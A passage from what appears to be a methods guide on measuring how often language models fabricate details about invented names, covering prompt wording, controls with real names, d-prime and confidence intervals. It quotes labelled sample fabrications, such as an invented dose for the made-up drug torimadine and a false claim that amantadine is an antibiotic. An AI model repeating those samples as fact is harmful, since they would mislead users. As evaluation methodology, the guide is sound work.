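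It is hard to confirm that no real court case shares an invented case's name, because many lower-court rulings never reach the main databases and common surnames recur. Citations to printed law reports usually give a volume and page, so the tester can give the invented case the citation of a page where a different case begins. A model that describes the invented case at that citation is then demonstrably wrong. A model that has learned which case is really there can also reject the question more easily.

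A tester can search bibliographic databases for a scientific paper's author, year and title, but a failed search doesn't prove that the paper doesn't exist. Allaf and Ozcan used PubMed and CrossRef to check the references in their models' answers, and sorted them into those they found, those they searched for but didn't find, and those they couldn't check because the database request failed. Counting the unchecked references as hallucinations raised the overall hallucination rate from 74.2% to 89.8%. They also warn that these databases don't reliably cover preprints, books, clinical guidelines or some journals. A tester who invents a paper by a real researcher should therefore also check the researcher's own publication list, and repeat any search that fails for technical reasons.

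Attributing an invented work to a living person can also cause harm. If a tester publishes a fluent description of a paper that a real scientist never wrote, people may cite the paper or hold the scientist responsible for its claims. Using authors who have died avoids most of this problem and makes it easier to find a complete list of their works.

### Correcting the premise but adding a false fact

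A model can reject the invented part of a probe and still make a mistake about the real part. When asked about *The Lodgers of Tallow Row*, it might reply, "Gissing wrote no novel with that title. His best-known book is *New Grub Street*, published in 1889." The model is right that Gissing wrote no such novel, but *New Grub Street* was published in 1891.

This reply contains no details about the invented novel, so it counts as an abstention in the fabrication rate. The wrong year is still an error that a user might repeat, and a fully invented probe is less likely to elicit such an error because it gives the model no real subject to discuss. Recording the error under a second label keeps both results, but the tester then needs reference answers for the real half, which makes the probe somewhat less convenient than a fully invented one.

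## Wording the question and fixing the test conditions

Once the list of names is fixed, the tester has to decide what to ask about them and under what conditions. These choices can change the fabrication rate as much as the choice of model does. The best evidence for this comes from tests that ask the same model several questions about the same names, because the names can't then explain differences in the rate.

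### How far the question moves the rate

Jung and Gonen asked about each name in PhantomBench in four ways: whether the thing exists, what it means or refers to, when it began or happened, and where. They gave the full benchmark to six open models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, the models fabricated on 16.2% of the existence questions, 33.4% of the meaning questions, 22.0% of the date questions, and 28.7% of the place questions.

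Gemma 3 12B raises all of these averages, since it fabricated on 87% of the meaning questions. The other five models averaged 10.2% for existence, 22.8% for meaning, 11.1% for dates and 17.7% for places. For these five, asking for a meaning still more than doubles the rate compared with asking about existence, but asking for a date hardly changes it.

The gaps are larger for some individual models. The table gives fabrication rates on a subset of 1,060 invented medical, scientific and legal terms.

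| Model | Year | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2025 | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 2025 | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

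GPT-OSS 20B seems to fabricate rarely when asked whether a term exists, but often when asked where it comes from. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fabrication rate is 35.0% when the question is about meaning and 2.3% when it is about date. On invented events, places and creative works, however, Gemini's rates for the four wordings were all between 28% and 37%, so a wording effect measured on one kind of name may not hold for another.

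Which of two models looks better can also depend on the question. By this measure, the larger Llama model fabricated less often than the smaller one when asked about existence, but about six times as often when asked about places. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. For questions about the places of invented entities, the rate fell from 33% to 16%, then rose to 43%. Jung and Gonen conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily more reliable. Two model families are too few to show why the largest models did worse, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a bigger model will abstain more.

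Jung and Gonen offer two explanations for the effect of the question. One is that models tend to accept the premise that the thing exists, and the other is that some questions limit the answer more tightly than others. A question about a date requires a date, while many different replies would pass as a meaning. Models also fabricated more on questions about a term's etymology, applications and relation to other terms, which leave similar freedom, than on questions about dates and places. This second explanation seems to conflict with SyntHal's finding that models can fabricate more easily on questions with few likely answers. Both effects may occur, since a model can build a meaning from the words in the name and can guess a country because there are few to choose from.

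The framing of a request matters too. The programming requests in *Refusing the Impossible* came in ten frames, such as a quick question, a job from a tech lead or an example for internal documentation. Models fabricated 21 percentage points more often when the request looked like routine work than when it was a question. Each request appeared in only one frame, so differences between the requests may explain some of that gap. A tester could rule this out by putting every name in every frame.

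### A short phrase or a free answer

Lu and colleagues put the same 3,000 SyntHal questions to four models under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's question. In the main condition, they told the model to answer with a single short phrase. In the second, they used no system prompt. In the third, they told the model to answer only if it knew the answer and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

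| Model (all 2024) | Short phrase required | No system prompt | Told to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

Qwen's fabrication rate fell from 87.1% to 27.2% when the researchers removed one short instruction, and to zero when they replaced it with another. Of the four models, Qwen had the highest rate under the first prompt, Gemma under the second, and Mistral under the third, so a claim that one of these models fabricates more than another means little unless it specifies the prompt.

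The demand for a short phrase is the most likely reason for the high rates in the first column. Models could have answered "Unknown", but they may be more used to declining in a full sentence, and a request for a phrase suggests that an answer exists. Removing the system prompt also removed the words "You are a helpful assistant", so the comparison isn't perfect. The researchers also cut off every answer after 64 tokens, which may have stopped some of the free answers before they reached a specific claim.

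Some tests ask for longer answers. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked for an overview of about 200 words that had to include three named details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The subjects were real, and many were obscure. The template doesn't mention declining as an option, yet GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, abstained on about half of the questions, while GPT-4.1 abstained on 0.3%. A demanding format therefore affects models unequally. These figures don't directly measure how models respond to invented names, but a probe using the same template would probably exaggerate the differences between models that abstain despite the format and models that comply with it.

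### Permission to say "unknown"

The third column of the SyntHal table shows how much effect explicit permission to abstain can have. Li and Shi include this permission in every question of NameRank, their test of how widely models recognize real people and things. Their prompt asks what the model knows about the subject and adds, "If you do not recognize this entity, respond with 'unknown'." Some of the 36 models they tested still wrote a confident biography every time.

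Li and Shi also tested three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a question that offered a more prominent way to decline. They showed each model two names and asked which it knew more about, allowing "neither" as an answer. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one the model knew, a model chose the invented name once. When both names were invented, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time.

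These models are much newer than those in SyntHal, and the result is encouraging. But they only had to choose an option, which makes the test closer to PhantomBench's existence questions than to its meaning questions. GPT-OSS 20B did well on existence questions but described most of the same terms when asked what they meant, so these three models might not abstain when asked for a biography.

Permission to abstain can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions, then repeated them with "Unknown" as a third option. The correct answer was always true or false. Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. When the researchers removed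 the option, the models got about 66% of those questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Meaningless options had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean", models often chose it, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding an option had little effect on multiple-choice questions that already had four answers.

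*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, reports a more favorable result. A system prompt told models to say "I don't know" instead of guessing if a question was unanswerable. This raised abstention without significantly reducing answers to questions that models should answer. The difference may arise because this instruction set a condition for abstaining, whereas "Unknown" in the logic test was simply one of three choices. Permission to abstain evidently reduces valid answers more in some tests than in others, so a tester who adds it to a probe should also add it to the questions about real names and count how many of those the model declines.

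The exact wording of the permission to answer "unknown" seems to matter less than whether the prompt includes it. Li and Shi tested four versions of their prompt on 136 subjects, all of which allowed "unknown" and asked for about 150 words. The overall recognition rate stayed between 50% and 53%, and any two versions led to the same verdict in 90% to 91% of cases. This is good evidence that rewording the prompt has little effect on recognition, but weaker evidence about fabrication, because NameRank gives zero both to a model that abstains and to one that invents a biography. A new wording could therefore turn many abstentions into fabrications without changing the score.

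### Reasoning effort

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tester can often set how much they reason. Jung and Gonen ran GPT-OSS 20B at low, medium and high effort. For the places of invented terms, its fabrication rate fell from 72.7% at low effort to 43.9% at medium. But these rates cover only completed answers, and at medium effort the model completed only 24.5% of its answers. In the rest, it used up its token limit while still reasoning.

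If a model finishes a share $f$ of its answers and fabricates in a share $r$ of those, then its rate over all the questions must lie in this range:

$$fr \;\le\; \text{rate} \;\le\; fr + (1 - f)$$

The lower limit applies if every unfinished answer would have been an abstention, and the upper limit applies if every one would have been a fabrication.

| Question about invented terms | Effort | Finished | Fabrication among finished answers | Possible rate over all questions |
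|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Low | 99.8% | 72.7% | 72.5% to 72.7% |
| Place | Medium | 24.5% | 43.9% | 10.8% to 86.2% |
| Meaning | Low | 99.9% | 54.8% | 54.7% to 54.8% |
| Meaning | Medium | 80.5% | 41.0% | 33.0% to 52.5% |

For places, the range at medium effort is so wide that extra reasoning may have helped or hurt. For meanings, even the upper limit at medium effort is below the rate at low effort, so the model fabricated less when it reasoned more. At high effort, it finished so few answers that Jung and Gonen did not report rates.

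They also found that the reasoning models they tested fabricated more than the others on every kind of question except those about existence. The models also differed in their training, so this doesn't show that reasoning was the cause.

Published tests treat unfinished answers differently, so a tester has to decide in advance how to count them. Jung and Gonen leave them out, while *Refusing the Impossible* counts an empty reply to an impossible request as a type of hallucination. It uses this rule because the judge model often labeled an empty answer a refusal when told that the request was impossible. Without such a rule, a model that never answers could get a good score. Raising the token limit helps but doesn't always solve the problem. One model in that test, MiniMax-M3, reached the token limit on 28 of 361 requests, and five of those remained unanswered with a limit of 131,072 tokens.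 The simplest solution is to report unfinished answers separately.

### Temperature and repeated sampling

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Lu and colleagues used zero throughout. Jung and Gonen used zero for the Gemini models and the default settings for each open model. Neither group compared temperatures, so their results don't show how much this setting matters for invented names. Ling and colleagues varied the temperature and found that models' tendency to choose the "Unknown" option changed little, but their questions were about logic.

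There is a reason to expect an effect. Nguyen and colleagues' balance $\Delta$ is the score of the likeliest first word of an answer minus that of the likeliest first word of an abstention. If those were the only two words available, the chance of starting an answer at temperature $T$ would be

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta / T}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is −1 for a particular name, so the model is slightly more likely to abstain than to answer. It would start an answer 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% of the time at 0.5, and never at zero. If $\Delta$ were +1, it would start an answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at zero. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce or raise the fabrication rate, depending on whether the model is more likely to abstain or to answer for most of the names. Real models have far more than two words to choose from,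 so this example illustrates the direction of the effect but not its size.

If the tester uses a temperature above zero, one answer per name may give an unrepresentative result for that name. Asking several times helps, but the tester then has to say which rate the report gives. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of fabricating each time, for every one of 100 names, and that the tester asks about each name ten times. About 10% of the answers will be fabrications, but the share of names with at least one will be

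$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$$

A different model might fabricate every time for ten of the names and never for the other 90. Its rate per answer would also be 10%, but only 10% of the names would ever get a fabricated answer. Asking again will often expose a fabrication by the first model, because it will probably abstain the next time, whereas the second model will repeat its error. Ten answers about one name also give a less precise estimate of the rate than single answers about ten names.

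Repeated runs don't always measure this variation. Robertson and colleagues averaged ten runs of 150 questions for each model, but their program chose new subjects each time, so averaging mainly reduces the effect of which questions were chosen.

### Follow-up turns and search tools

The PhantomBench, SyntHal and NameRank results come from single questions, so they don't show what a model does when the user replies "Are you sure?" or insists that the entity exists. To measure this, a tester should write the follow-up messages in advance, use the same ones for every name, and report the fabrication rate for each turn. Otherwise, the score of a model that fabricates and then retracts will depend on where the tester stopped.

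A scripted reply is also useful when the model's response includes a request for more information. If the response reports no record of Storyhouse and requests an address, a single-turn test ends with an abstention. A second turn that supplies an invented address in Hong Kong would test whether the new detail leads the model to start describing the shop.

The evidence on search tools is an informal observation, with no rates reported. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude now search the web before answering, and that this often helps them abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare real terms, for which it may return a few poor matches, and to make models too cautious in languages with little online text. Some institutions can't allow web searches because of privacy or security concerns.

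A test with search turned off measures what the model does without outside information. With search on, it measures the whole product, including whether the model searched and how it interpreted the results. The tester should report the two separately. When search is on, the tester should also save the queries and the returned pages, because the model may have answered without searching or found a page about something else with a similar name.

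### Templates that work across categories

A template is a question with a gap for the name. Because a single template can give an atypical fabrication rate, a tester should use several and put every name into each one. Five templates and 100 names make 500 questions, which is usually manageable. If that is too many, the tester can use two templates per name and rotate them so that each template is used with a similar mix of names.

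Questions that look interchangeable may test different things. PhantomBench's place questions for terms include "Where was 'X' discovered?" and "Where is the term 'X' commonly used?" A model could answer the second by guessing "in medicine" from the term's wording, while the first requires a location such as a city or a laboratory. Its existence questions include both "Is 'X' a real term?" and "Have you heard of the term 'X'?" A model could truthfully answer no to the second even if the term exists. Reporting a rate for each template, along with the average, shows whether one template is responsible for the result.

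To compare fabrication rates across categories, the tester needs the same question templates for all of them. Jung and Gonen word their questions differently for terms, events and other entities. They ask "When did the event 'X' take place?" about an event and "When did 'X' first emerge?" about a term. This makes the questions sound natural, but a difference in rates between categories could then come from the wording as well as from the category. "What can you tell me about X?" suits a drug, a bookstore and a treaty equally well. The tester can add questions that suit only one category, such as one about a drug's dose, and leave them out of the comparison.

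Small details should also stay the same. PhantomBench puts its names in quotation marks and SyntHal doesn't. Quotation marks may or may not make a name look doubtful, but a tester who uses them for invented names has to use them for real ones too.

### One list of drug names, two headline rates

Suppose the hospital now has 100 invented drug names that have passed its checks. It tests two assistants with two templates:

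- "What is the usual adult dose of [drug]? Give only the dose."
- "What is the usual adult dose of [drug]? If you don't recognize the drug, say so."

| Template | Assistant A, names with an invented dose | Assistant B, names with an invented dose |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the dose | 62 | 30 |
| Say so if you don't recognize it | 8 | 14 |

Someone who saw only the first row could report that Assistant A invents doses for 62% of nonexistent drugs and recommend that the hospital buy Assistant B. Someone who saw only the second row could report a rate of 8% and recommend Assistant A. Both rates are accurate for the same 100 names. Averaging the rows gives Assistant A a rate of 35%, which isn't its rate on either question the hospital asked.

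Assistant A invented a dose under both templates for 7 names, under the first only for 55, under the second only for 1, and under neither for 37. For the 55, it could abstain when the wording made that easy. The 7 deserve a closer look because Assistant A invented doses for them even when the wording permitted it to abstain. These names may resemble those of real drugs, or one may belong to a real drug that the register search missed.

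One template adds a demand for a bare dose to the question, and the other adds permission to abstain. A third template with only the plain question would separate the effects of these two additions. If Assistant A invented 25 doses in reply to it, the demand for a bare dose would account for 37 of the 54 points between its two rates, and the permission to abstain would account for the other 17.

The hospital should base its choice on the template closest to how its staff will use the assistant. If they type short questions with no instructions, the plain template is probably the closest. If the hospital controls the system prompt, it can put the permission there and test again, including real drugs to check that the assistant still gives their doses.

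### Recording the settings

Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs the settings as well as the names. The hospital's record might look like this:

| Setting | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | The full version name, the date of the test, and whether it ran through an app or a programming interface |
| Questions | The exact text of every template, including quotation marks, and which names went into each |
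| System prompt | The full text, or "none supplied", with any default text that the software adds |
| Answer format | Any required length or form, and any permission to abstain |
| Reasoning | The effort setting, the token limit and the number of unfinished answers |
| Sampling | The temperature, any other sampling settings, and the number of answers per name |
| Conversation | The number of turns, the text of any follow-up, and whether each name had a new conversation |
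| Tools | Search on or off, and the saved queries and results if on |

The test record should list the value of each setting instead of "default settings", because defaults differ between models and a provider can change them. It should also include the system prompt, since some software inserts one when the tester leaves it blank. Consumer apps usually have a long system prompt that the tester can't see. In that case the record should say that the prompt was hidden, and the hospital should treat the rate as a result for that app on that date.

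## Real-name controls and the size of the test

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a fabrication rate of zero, so a low rate proves little unless the tester also knows how often the model declines to answer about real entities. Some of those refusals are false refusals, meaning the model could have described the entity.

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues measured how often 13 models from 2024 accepted invented entities as real and how often they declined questions about real subjects. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 13.18% of the invented entities, against 42.31% for GPT-4o. But Llama also declined 83.09% of 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages, while GPT-4o declined 4.13%. Because Llama abstained almost as often on real subjects as on invented ones, its lower acceptance rate alone doesn't show that it is more reliable.

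Bang and colleagues count all these refusals as false, because they assume the models were trained on Wikipedia. That is too strict for a small model, which can't retain everything in its training data. Many of the questions were hard, such as who played flute on the song "Living in the Material World". When Llama did answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, so many of its refusals were probably sensible. It declined far fewer of another 250 questions, which asked for at least a paragraph about better-known subjects.

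| Model (all 2024) | Invented entities accepted | Short Wikipedia questions declined | Longer Wikipedia questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

The choice of real questions changes which model looks better. With the short questions as controls, GPT-4o's abstention rate is 54 percentage points higher on invented subjects than on real ones, and Llama-3.1-8B's is 4 points higher. With the longer questions, the gaps are 58 points for GPT-4o and 64 for Llama. Neither set closely matches the task for the invented entities, which was only to describe them in general terms.

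### Abstention on invented and common names

Jung and Gonen used closer controls in PhantomBench. They took common names from the sources they had used to build the invented ones, and asked about both sets in the same four ways. They plotted each model's abstention rate on invented names against its rate on common names. An ideal model would always abstain on invented names and never on common ones.

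Many of the eight models were fairly close to that ideal. But the three that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Jung and Gonen suggest that a general tendency to abstain may explain part of these models' good performance.

The plot may be somewhat unfair to these models, because some questions about common concepts have no good answer. Nobody can say where fever "was discovered", for example. Jung and Gonen found that abstentions on common concepts were more often replies that the concept is real but has no particular date or place, which may be correct. The two sets also differ in their mix of subjects. The invented set includes 60 legal terms and 100 elections, while the common set includes no legal terms and only 23 elections.

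### Choosing the real names

Real-name controls should belong to the same category as the invented names, because some models avoid whole subjects. Two Gemma 2 models scored 0% for fabrication on HalluLens's invented medicines because they declined to discuss any medicine. A hospital that tested only invented drugs would have mistaken these refusals for an ability to recognize invented drugs.

Both sets should also use the same question and settings, and the real names should be about as long in tokens as the invented ones. For "fluvosartan", the hospital could use the real drugs losartan, which doctors prescribe very widely, and azilsartan, which is much less common. Both names also end in "-sartan".

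The tester needs both famous and niche names because declining to answer is a mistake for some real names and reasonable for others. A model that declines to give the dose of losartan is almost certainly making a false refusal, but it may lack the information for a niche drug. Recognition of real names varies widely. Li and Shi found that models recognized 92% of named machine learning methods on average, but only 9% of the people listed as authors of GPT-5's system card, the document describing the model's safety tests. A model would be right to decline to describe most of those people.

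Robertson and colleagues give an example of useful abstention on real subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on about 30.0% of them and Gemma on about 58.7%. Llama abstained on most of the rest, while Gemma hardly abstained. Llama's additional abstentions did not reduce the number of subjects it described correctly.

To identify false refusals, the tester can ask about each real name again in a separate conversation, with wording that discourages the model from declining, and check the answer against a reference. A model that gives the right dose there but declines in the main test has made a false refusal. As with invented names the model gets wrong, the tester shouldn't drop a real name just because the model declined to answer about it in the main test.

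A few of the real names should also look invented. Galeone and colleagues included ten questions with such names, including one about the capital of Vanuatu, in a harder set that also had 25 easy real questions and 20 obscure ones. One of the obscure questions asks for the capital of Nauru, which has no official capital. The correct response is that there is none, but a grader using a careless rubric could count that as a refusal, so testers should check that every control question has an answer.

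### Two ways to combine the rates

Let $H$ be the abstention rate on invented names and $F$ the abstention rate on real ones. The simplest summary is the difference, $H - F$. It is 1 for a model that always abstains on invented names and never on real ones, and 0 for a model that abstains equally often on both.

Suppose the hospital tests two more assistants on invented drugs and on real drugs that its staff often ask about.

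| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on invented drugs ($H$) | 95% | 80% |
| Abstention on real drugs ($F$) | 40% | 5% |
| Difference ($H - F$) | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| $d'$ | 1.90 | 2.49 |

Assistant C fabricates on only 5% of the invented drugs, against 20% for Assistant D, but both summary measures favor D.

The difference treats an extra percentage point of refusals on real names as being as bad as an extra point of fabrication. If the tester has matched each invented name with a real one, the difference is also a lower bound on the share of pairs the model handled correctly, by abstaining on the invented name and answering the real one. Assistant C abstained on 95% of the invented drugs and answered about 60% of the real ones, so it handled at least about 55% of the pairs correctly. The tester can also calculate the exact share, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did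 in *AgentAbstain* for models carrying out tasks with software tools. A model that always refuses scores zero on this measure, and the best of their 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

The other measure, $d'$ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For a fictitious-entity probe, the evidence is how unfamiliar a name registers as being, and the model abstains when this is high enough. $d'$ is the distance between the averages for invented and real names, measured in units of their spread:

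$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.95)$ is 1.645. The results for the two assistants are

$$d'_C = 1.645 - (-0.253) = 1.90, \qquad d'_D = 0.842 - (-1.645) = 2.49$$

The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

It is −0.70 for Assistant C and 0.40 for Assistant D. The lower value means that C is readier to abstain.

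These formulas assume that unfamiliarity follows a normal curve with the same spread for real and invented names. If a more cautious prompt moves only the threshold, $d'$ should stay the same. The tester could then predict that Assistant C, if adjusted to decline only 5% of real drugs, would abstain on 60% of the invented ones, well below D's 80%. The difference between C's abstention rates on invented and real drugs would change with the threshold, rising from 0.55 to 0.66 at a moderate setting and returning to 0.55 at the 5% setting.

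Evidence from other tasks gives some support to the assumption about prompts. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, after a prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of them were. Changing the stated percentage clearly moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not nearly all the same, and clearly moved $d'$ in three of them. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe and safe requests. The assumption about the normal curve is more doubtful for a mixture of famous and niche names, which may form two groups. It is better to calculate $d'$ for each group separately.

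### When to report the raw rates instead

A summary measure can't show which of the two rates changed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* makes this point about its own measure, the gap between real and invented things, which shrank after training on synthetic documents. The gap shrank because the trained models had become more credulous. The average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343 for the invented things and barely moved for the real ones, from 0.946 to 0.963.

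Similar declines in the gap between scores for real and made-up things can have nearly opposite causes. When Nutter and colleagues used classifiers to read the internal activity of a related set of models, the gap also shrank, but mainly because the score for real things fell from 76% to 60%. The score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

Raw rates are also safer when either one is close to 0% or 100%, because $z$ is infinite at both ends. A common fix is to add half an abstention and half an answer to each set before calculating the rates. With this correction, a model that abstains on all 50 invented names has a $z(H)$ of 2.33, and one that abstains on all 200 has 2.81, so the second model would get a higher $d'$ just because its test was longer.

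The two measures can also rank models differently. In HalluLens, with the short Wikipedia questions as controls, Qwen2.5-14B has a slightly larger difference than GPT-4o (0.544 against 0.536) but a much lower $d'$ (1.53 against 1.93). Neither measure is enough to decide which model to use, since that depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often each kind of question comes up.

Suppose hospital staff ask about 1,000 drugs and 10 of them don't exist. On average, Assistant C would invent a dose for 0.5 of the nonexistent drugs and decline to answer for 396 of the real ones. Assistant D would invent 2 doses and decline to answer for about 50 real drugs. Choosing C over D would prevent one or two invented doses but add almost 350 refusals for real drugs. This calculation requires the raw rates, so the hospital should publish them even if it also gives a summary measure.

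### How many names the test needs

A model that fabricates details about 5 of 50 names has a measured fabrication rate of 10%, but another 50 names could easily give a different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. If the tester repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model fabricates nothing on the test, the interval has zero width, which implies that the true rate is exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.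 *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results.

For $x$ fabrications among $n$ names, the two ends of the Wilson interval are

$$\frac{x + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{x(n-x)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

where $z$ is now just the number 1.96. For 5 fabrications in 50 names, it runs from about 4% to 21%.

| Names | Interval if the measured rate is 10% | Interval if there are no fabrications |
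|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0% to 0.4% |

Even a perfect result on 200 names leaves room for a true rate of about 1.9%. (The limit of 1.5% given earlier for 200 names without a collision is one-sided, which makes it slightly lower.)

A test also needs enough real names. If a model declined one of Galeone and colleagues' ten odd-sounding real names, the interval for its refusal rate would run from 2% to 40%. For most tests, it is sensible to use about as many real names as invented ones, and more if the tester wants separate rates for famous and niche names.

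Comparing two models takes more names than many testers expect. A tester needs about 200 names per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 20%, and nearly 700 per model if the rates are 10% and 15%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this calculation.

Testing both models on the same names usually reduces the number of names needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall rates. Suppose one model fabricates on 30 of 200 names and another on 20, with 18 names in common. If the results are treated as separate tests, the difference is 5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 11.5, so the models might be equally good. Comparing them name by name narrows the interval to between 1.4 and 8.6 points, which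 is good evidence that the second model fabricates less.

### Several questions about one name

Fifty names with ten question templates produce 500 answers, but they provide less information than one answer about each of 500 names, because answers about the same name tend to be correlated. A model that treats "torimadine" as a real drug, for example, will probably fabricate under several of the templates.

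Survey researchers estimate the loss with a quantity called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model tests. If $m$ is the number of answers per name and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same name, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1), \qquad \text{effective number of answers} = \frac{\text{total answers}}{\text{design effect}}$$

For 50 names and ten templates, the result depends heavily on $\rho$:

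| Correlation between answers about one name | Design effect | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 179 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |

With a measured rate of 10%, 500 independent answers would give an interval from about 8% to 13%. If the correlation is 0.5, the interval should run from about 5% to 18%.

Miller found a substantial effect in a similar test of 250 math problems, each posed in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 percentage points when he treated all 2,500 answers as independent, and 1.62 when he allowed for the shared problems. By the formula above, the 2,500 answers gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The loss of precision can be larger when trials are repeated under the same conditions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which repeated trials in this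 way, reports intervals a median of 4.1 times wider after allowing for the repetition.

A tester can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole names, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Group all the answers about each name, including every template and repeat.
2. Draw names at random until there are as many as in the original list, putting each one back after drawing it. A name drawn twice contributes all its answers twice.
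3. Calculate the fabrication rate from the drawn names.
4. Repeat the last two steps several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

For example, suppose four names have 10, 6, 0 and 0 fabrications in ten answers each, an overall rate of 40%. A resample of names that draws the first twice and the last two once each gives 50%. One that draws the second once, the third twice and the fourth once gives 15%. Resampling the 40 answers individually would hide most of this variation, because it would not keep each name's answers together.

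The same procedure works for the difference and $d'$. The tester resamples invented and real names separately, or resamples whole pairs if each invented name has a matched real one. To compare two models, the tester uses the same drawn names for both.

The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few names, and GYROval gives about 50 groups as a usual minimum for related methods. The bootstrap also fails if the model never fabricates, because every resample gives a rate of zero. In that case, the tester can count each name once and use the Wilson interval. If the model abstains all ten times on each of 50 names, the upper limit is 7.1% for the share of names with at least one fabrication in ten answers.

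Resampling by name also treats the templates as fixed, so the interval doesn't account for how the rate might change with a new wording. And it treats the names as independent, which may be wrong because many PhantomBench names share a pattern such as "Battle for", and a model that accepts one name may be more likely to accept others with the same pattern. A tester who builds names this way should resample whole patterns.

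## Scoring hedged and mixed answers

Suppose a tester asks what torimadine, one of the hospital's invented drugs, is for. A plain fabrication would be, "Torimadine lowers blood pressure. The usual dose is 5 mg once a day, and it can cause swollen ankles." A plain abstention would be, "I have no record of that drug." Many answers are harder to classify:

- A hedged guess: "I'm not sure, but torimadine might be for migraine."
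- A guess from the parts of the name: "I don't recognize this drug. The ending resembles that of amantadine, so it could be an antiviral."
- A suggested correction: "I can't find torimadine. Do you mean amantadine?"
- A request for context: "I don't recognize the name. Where did you see it?"
- A refusal that presumes existence: "Torimadine has no single approved use, so please ask your doctor."
- A labeled hypothetical: "I know of no such drug. If there were one, it might be an antihistamine."
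- A denial followed by a false fact about something else: "I have no record of torimadine. Amantadine, which sounds similar, is an antibiotic."

Amantadine is a real drug, but it isn't an antibiotic.

### What counts as fabrication under each rubric

Lu and colleagues have the strictest rule about guesses. In SyntHal, they told their judge model to label an answer a hallucination if it gives any specific value for the fact in question, however hedged, as in "I am not sure, but his name might be John." Any answer without a specific value counts as a refusal, even if it is off topic, so a model that gave only off-topic answers would have a fabrication rate of zero.

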